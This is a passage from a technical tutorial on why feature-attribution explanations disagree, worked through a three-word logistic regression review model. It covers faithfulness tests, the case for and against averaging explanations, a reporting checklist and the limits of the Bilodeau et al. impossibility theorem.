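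Showing both explanations is reasonable if the reader can tell what each one measures. According to Sarpong and Commey, an emerging consensus in biomedical work favours reporting several methods side by side and analysing their disagreement with the settings held constant. Covert and colleagues warn that more detailed explanations can overload people and give them a false sense of understanding. It helps to label each set of scores with a sentence, such as "Deleting 'good' lowers the log-odds by 3" for A and "Compared with the corpus average, 'good' adds 0.117 to the probability" for B.

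A benchmark usually can't determine which method to use. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets, with logistic regression among the models. One of its measures, Faithfulness Estimate, ranges from −1 to 1 and tests whether altering features changes the prediction as the scores suggest. A simple version for the worked case is the correlation between the three scores and the effects of removing each word.

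| How the test removes words and measures the effect | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| deletion, log-odds | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| background, probability | 0.80 | 0.995 |

Each explanation scores best on the test that shares its settings. Covert and colleagues found the same on images of handwritten digits when they removed the most important pixels and measured how much the model's loss rose. When the test replaced pixels with zeros, Shapley values that also used zeros scored 10.29, and Shapley values based on a surrogate trained to handle missing pixels scored 4.44. When the test used that surrogate instead, the order reversed, with scores of 0.47 and 3.15.

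Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right either. *XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as a practical sign of robustness, but not as proof that the model learned a correct or causal relationship. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) point out in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* that methods can agree closely and all be wrong. This happened earlier, when every scoring method gave "slow" a positive score because the model read the placeholder.

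### Averaging explanations

Some researchers propose combining conflicting explanations into one. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) argues that the average has a smaller squared error than the typical method. For one word, let t be the true score, eⱼ the score from method j, and ē the average of the methods' scores. Then

(ē − t)² = average of (eⱼ − t)² − average of (eⱼ − ē)²

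The last term measures how much the methods disagree. It can't be negative, so the averaged score is at least as accurate as the individual methods are on average. This is a good reason to average repeated runs of one method, where t is the score the method would reach with unlimited samples.

The argument is weaker for different methods, because it assumes they all estimate the same t. On the log-odds, "good" has a score of 3 with deletion and 0.6 with the background, which average to 1.8. If the question is about deletion, the true score is 3. The two methods then have squared errors of 0 and 5.76, or 2.88 on average. The averaged explanation has a squared error of 1.44, which is lower than that average but higher than the error of deletion alone.

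The value 1.8 equals 3 × (1 − 0.4), the score that "good" would have against a corpus in which 40% of documents contain it, but no one asked for a comparison with such a corpus. Averaging A and B directly is worse because it adds log-odds to probabilities.

Normalising the scores before averaging them removes their units, but the scores still measure different things. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scales each explanation to length 1 and then averages explanations of three different models. If you apply the same scaling to A and B, the average gives "good" 0.74, "friendly" 0.45 and "slow" −0.43. This ranking looks much like A's and hides that B scores "friendly" slightly above "good". An average across models also no longer explains any single model's prediction.

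*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) notes that attributions lack a common scale, so it combines rankings instead. It also penalises features whose signs differ between methods, treating the difference as a symptom of instability. But signs can differ for good reason, as the marginal and conditional values for "service" did. Penalising such a word would make it look less important without showing why its signs differ.

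*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) chooses the weights of the average to improve robustness and faithfulness, and proves that this works by its own criteria. This helps someone who has already chosen a criterion, but it doesn't remove the need to choose one. A faithfulness measure has to alter the input in some way, and the comparison of A and B shows how much the choice of alteration can matter.

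For diagnosis, averaging is best kept to repeated runs with identical settings. Averaging across settings removes the evidence needed to find the cause.

### A protocol and a reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey presents the checks described earlier, in the same order, as a four-step protocol. Step 1 covers the output and the features, step 2 the treatment of absent features, and step 3 the approximation error. Step 4 is to report a disagreement as substantive only if everything in the first three steps matches.

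In step 1 of the worked case, the unaltered review gives 2 for A and 0.881 for B. Recalculating B on the log-odds changes its scores to 0.6, 1 and −1. Step 2 shows that A and B use different references, and switching B to deletion changes its scores to 3, 1 and −1, the same as A's. There is nothing to measure in step 3 because both calculations are exact. There is no substantive disagreement to report.

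When a comparison involves LIME, the protocol needs an extra step to check the neighbourhood before step 4. LIME and the Shapley value can pass the first three steps and still differ because their neighbourhoods and the constraints on the fitted line differ. Under a literal reading of the protocol, this difference would count as substantive. The extra check is consistent with the survey's approach, since the survey states elsewhere that a comparison should hold the perturbation distribution constant.

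The survey also proposes a ten-item checklist, R1 to R10, for studies that report attributions. The table applies it to the worked case.

| Item | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| R1: model and output | three-word logistic regression; log-odds of 2 | same model; probability of 0.881 |
| R2: features and display | three distinct words; signed scores | same |
| R3: reference | a review with no words | corpus with "good" in 80% of documents and neither other word |
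| R4: meaning of absence | deletion | marginal average over the corpus |
| R5: sampling design | all eight combinations, Shapley weights | same |
| R6: mathematical properties | Shapley properties; scores add up to 2 − (−1) = 3 | Shapley properties; scores add up to 0.881 − 0.758, about 0.122 |
| R7: budget and noise | exact, no seed | exact for this corpus, no seed |
| R8: sanity check | with random coefficients, the scores become those coefficients | with random coefficients, the scores change |
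| R9: faithfulness and stability | matches all eight log-odds exactly; identical on every run | misses the average probability by up to 0.044; identical on every run |
| R10: known failure modes | scores aren't changes in probability | scores depend on the corpus, which has no reviews with "friendly" or "slow" |

A reader can find the cause of the disagreement in R1, R3 and R4 without running anything. For R9, the survey calls for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Pereira and colleagues measure stability by comparing the explanations of 20 slightly altered copies of an input. A feature that is either 0 or 1 cannot be altered slightly, so the table reports variation between runs instead.

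Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, and it covers only methods that return additive scores. A report on Anchors should also give the precision threshold, the estimated precision and any other equally short sets of words that meet the threshold. A report on LIME should include the kernel width and penalty. The software version is worth reporting for any tool, since a change of defaults can change the explanation.

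### An impossibility theorem and its limits

The theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) is about whether someone who sees only an explanation's scores can tell how the model behaves near the input. Sarpong and Commey cite the paper as proof that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, but the theorem doesn't address that question.

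Fix an input x, a feature j, a distance δ above zero and a background distribution μ. Choose two possible behaviours, g₀ and g₁, each describing the output as feature j varies from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. Within a class of models F, let F₀ contain those that follow g₀ on this interval when the other features keep their values in x, and let F₁ contain those that follow g₁. A test h uses the scores to decide between them and returns the probability of choosing g₁. Its quality depends on its worst cases:

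specificity = lowest value of 1 − h(scores) over the models in F₀

sensitivity = lowest value of h(scores) over the models in F₁

(Strictly, each is an infimum, which the test may approach without reaching.) The theorem states that, for every complete and linear attribution method and every test h,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

provided that two assumptions hold. A test that ignores the scores and decides at random already achieves equality, so no test based on the scores can guarantee a better result.

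"Complete" means the scores add up to f(x) minus the average of f over μ. "Linear" means if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The assumptions are:

- Feature j can take every value in some open interval that contains the range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ, and the background gives positive probability to the part of that interval outside the range.
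- For each of the two behaviours, F contains every function that follows it whenever feature j is within δ of xⱼ, whatever the other features are, and that is continuous and made of two linear pieces elsewhere.

An example with one feature shows why the scores can be uninformative. The input is x = 1, δ = 0.5, and the background always equals 0. One model returns x, and another returns 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both return 0 at the background and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in both. But near the input, the first model's output rises with x and the second's falls. The proof constructs such pairs for any two behaviours.

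#### What it implies for simple models

The theorem doesn't apply to a logistic regression on word presence. Its features are only 0 or 1, which violates the first assumption, and its log-odds are linear in those features, which violates the second. If the features are TF-IDF values or document length, the first assumption may hold, but the second still fails. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods correctly identify linear models.

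However, a word that the review shares with every background document has a SHAP score of zero, whatever its coefficient.

An explanation can be unreliable even when the model is too simple for the theorem to apply. Bilodeau and colleagues also study a family of such models that includes ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that for ax² − x at x = 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. If the background has an average of 0 and an average square of 0.6, the signs differ for a between 0.5 and 2.5, or about 30% of the time. For this member of the family, the printed condition restricts only the average square, but the result also seems to need an average near zero. If every background value is 0.775, the average square is still about 0.6, but the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

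The theorem also doesn't imply that methods must disagree. SHAP and Integrated Gradients could return identical scores that give no information about the model's local behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or leave-one-out, which aren't complete in general, though they may be limited for other reasons.

Two other impossibility results are more relevant to simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate feature scores can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of what it calls correlated features, and that scores for groups avoid the problem. The rule that requires both "not" and "bad" illustrates the general idea, since no sum of separate word scores can reproduce it, but a score for the pair can. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly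 the same information. The proof relies on there being equally good models that use the features differently, like the three "San Francisco" models. The result is a problem for conclusions meant to hold after retraining, but the coefficients of one saved model remain unambiguous.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. With continuous features, this can take many evaluations. In their example, with ten features and a model whose output can't change too quickly, it takes about 20,000 to detect more than 90% of the relevant effects without false alarms. A bag-of-words model is much easier to query. To find the effect of deleting "slow" from the three-word review, you only need to run the model with and without the word.
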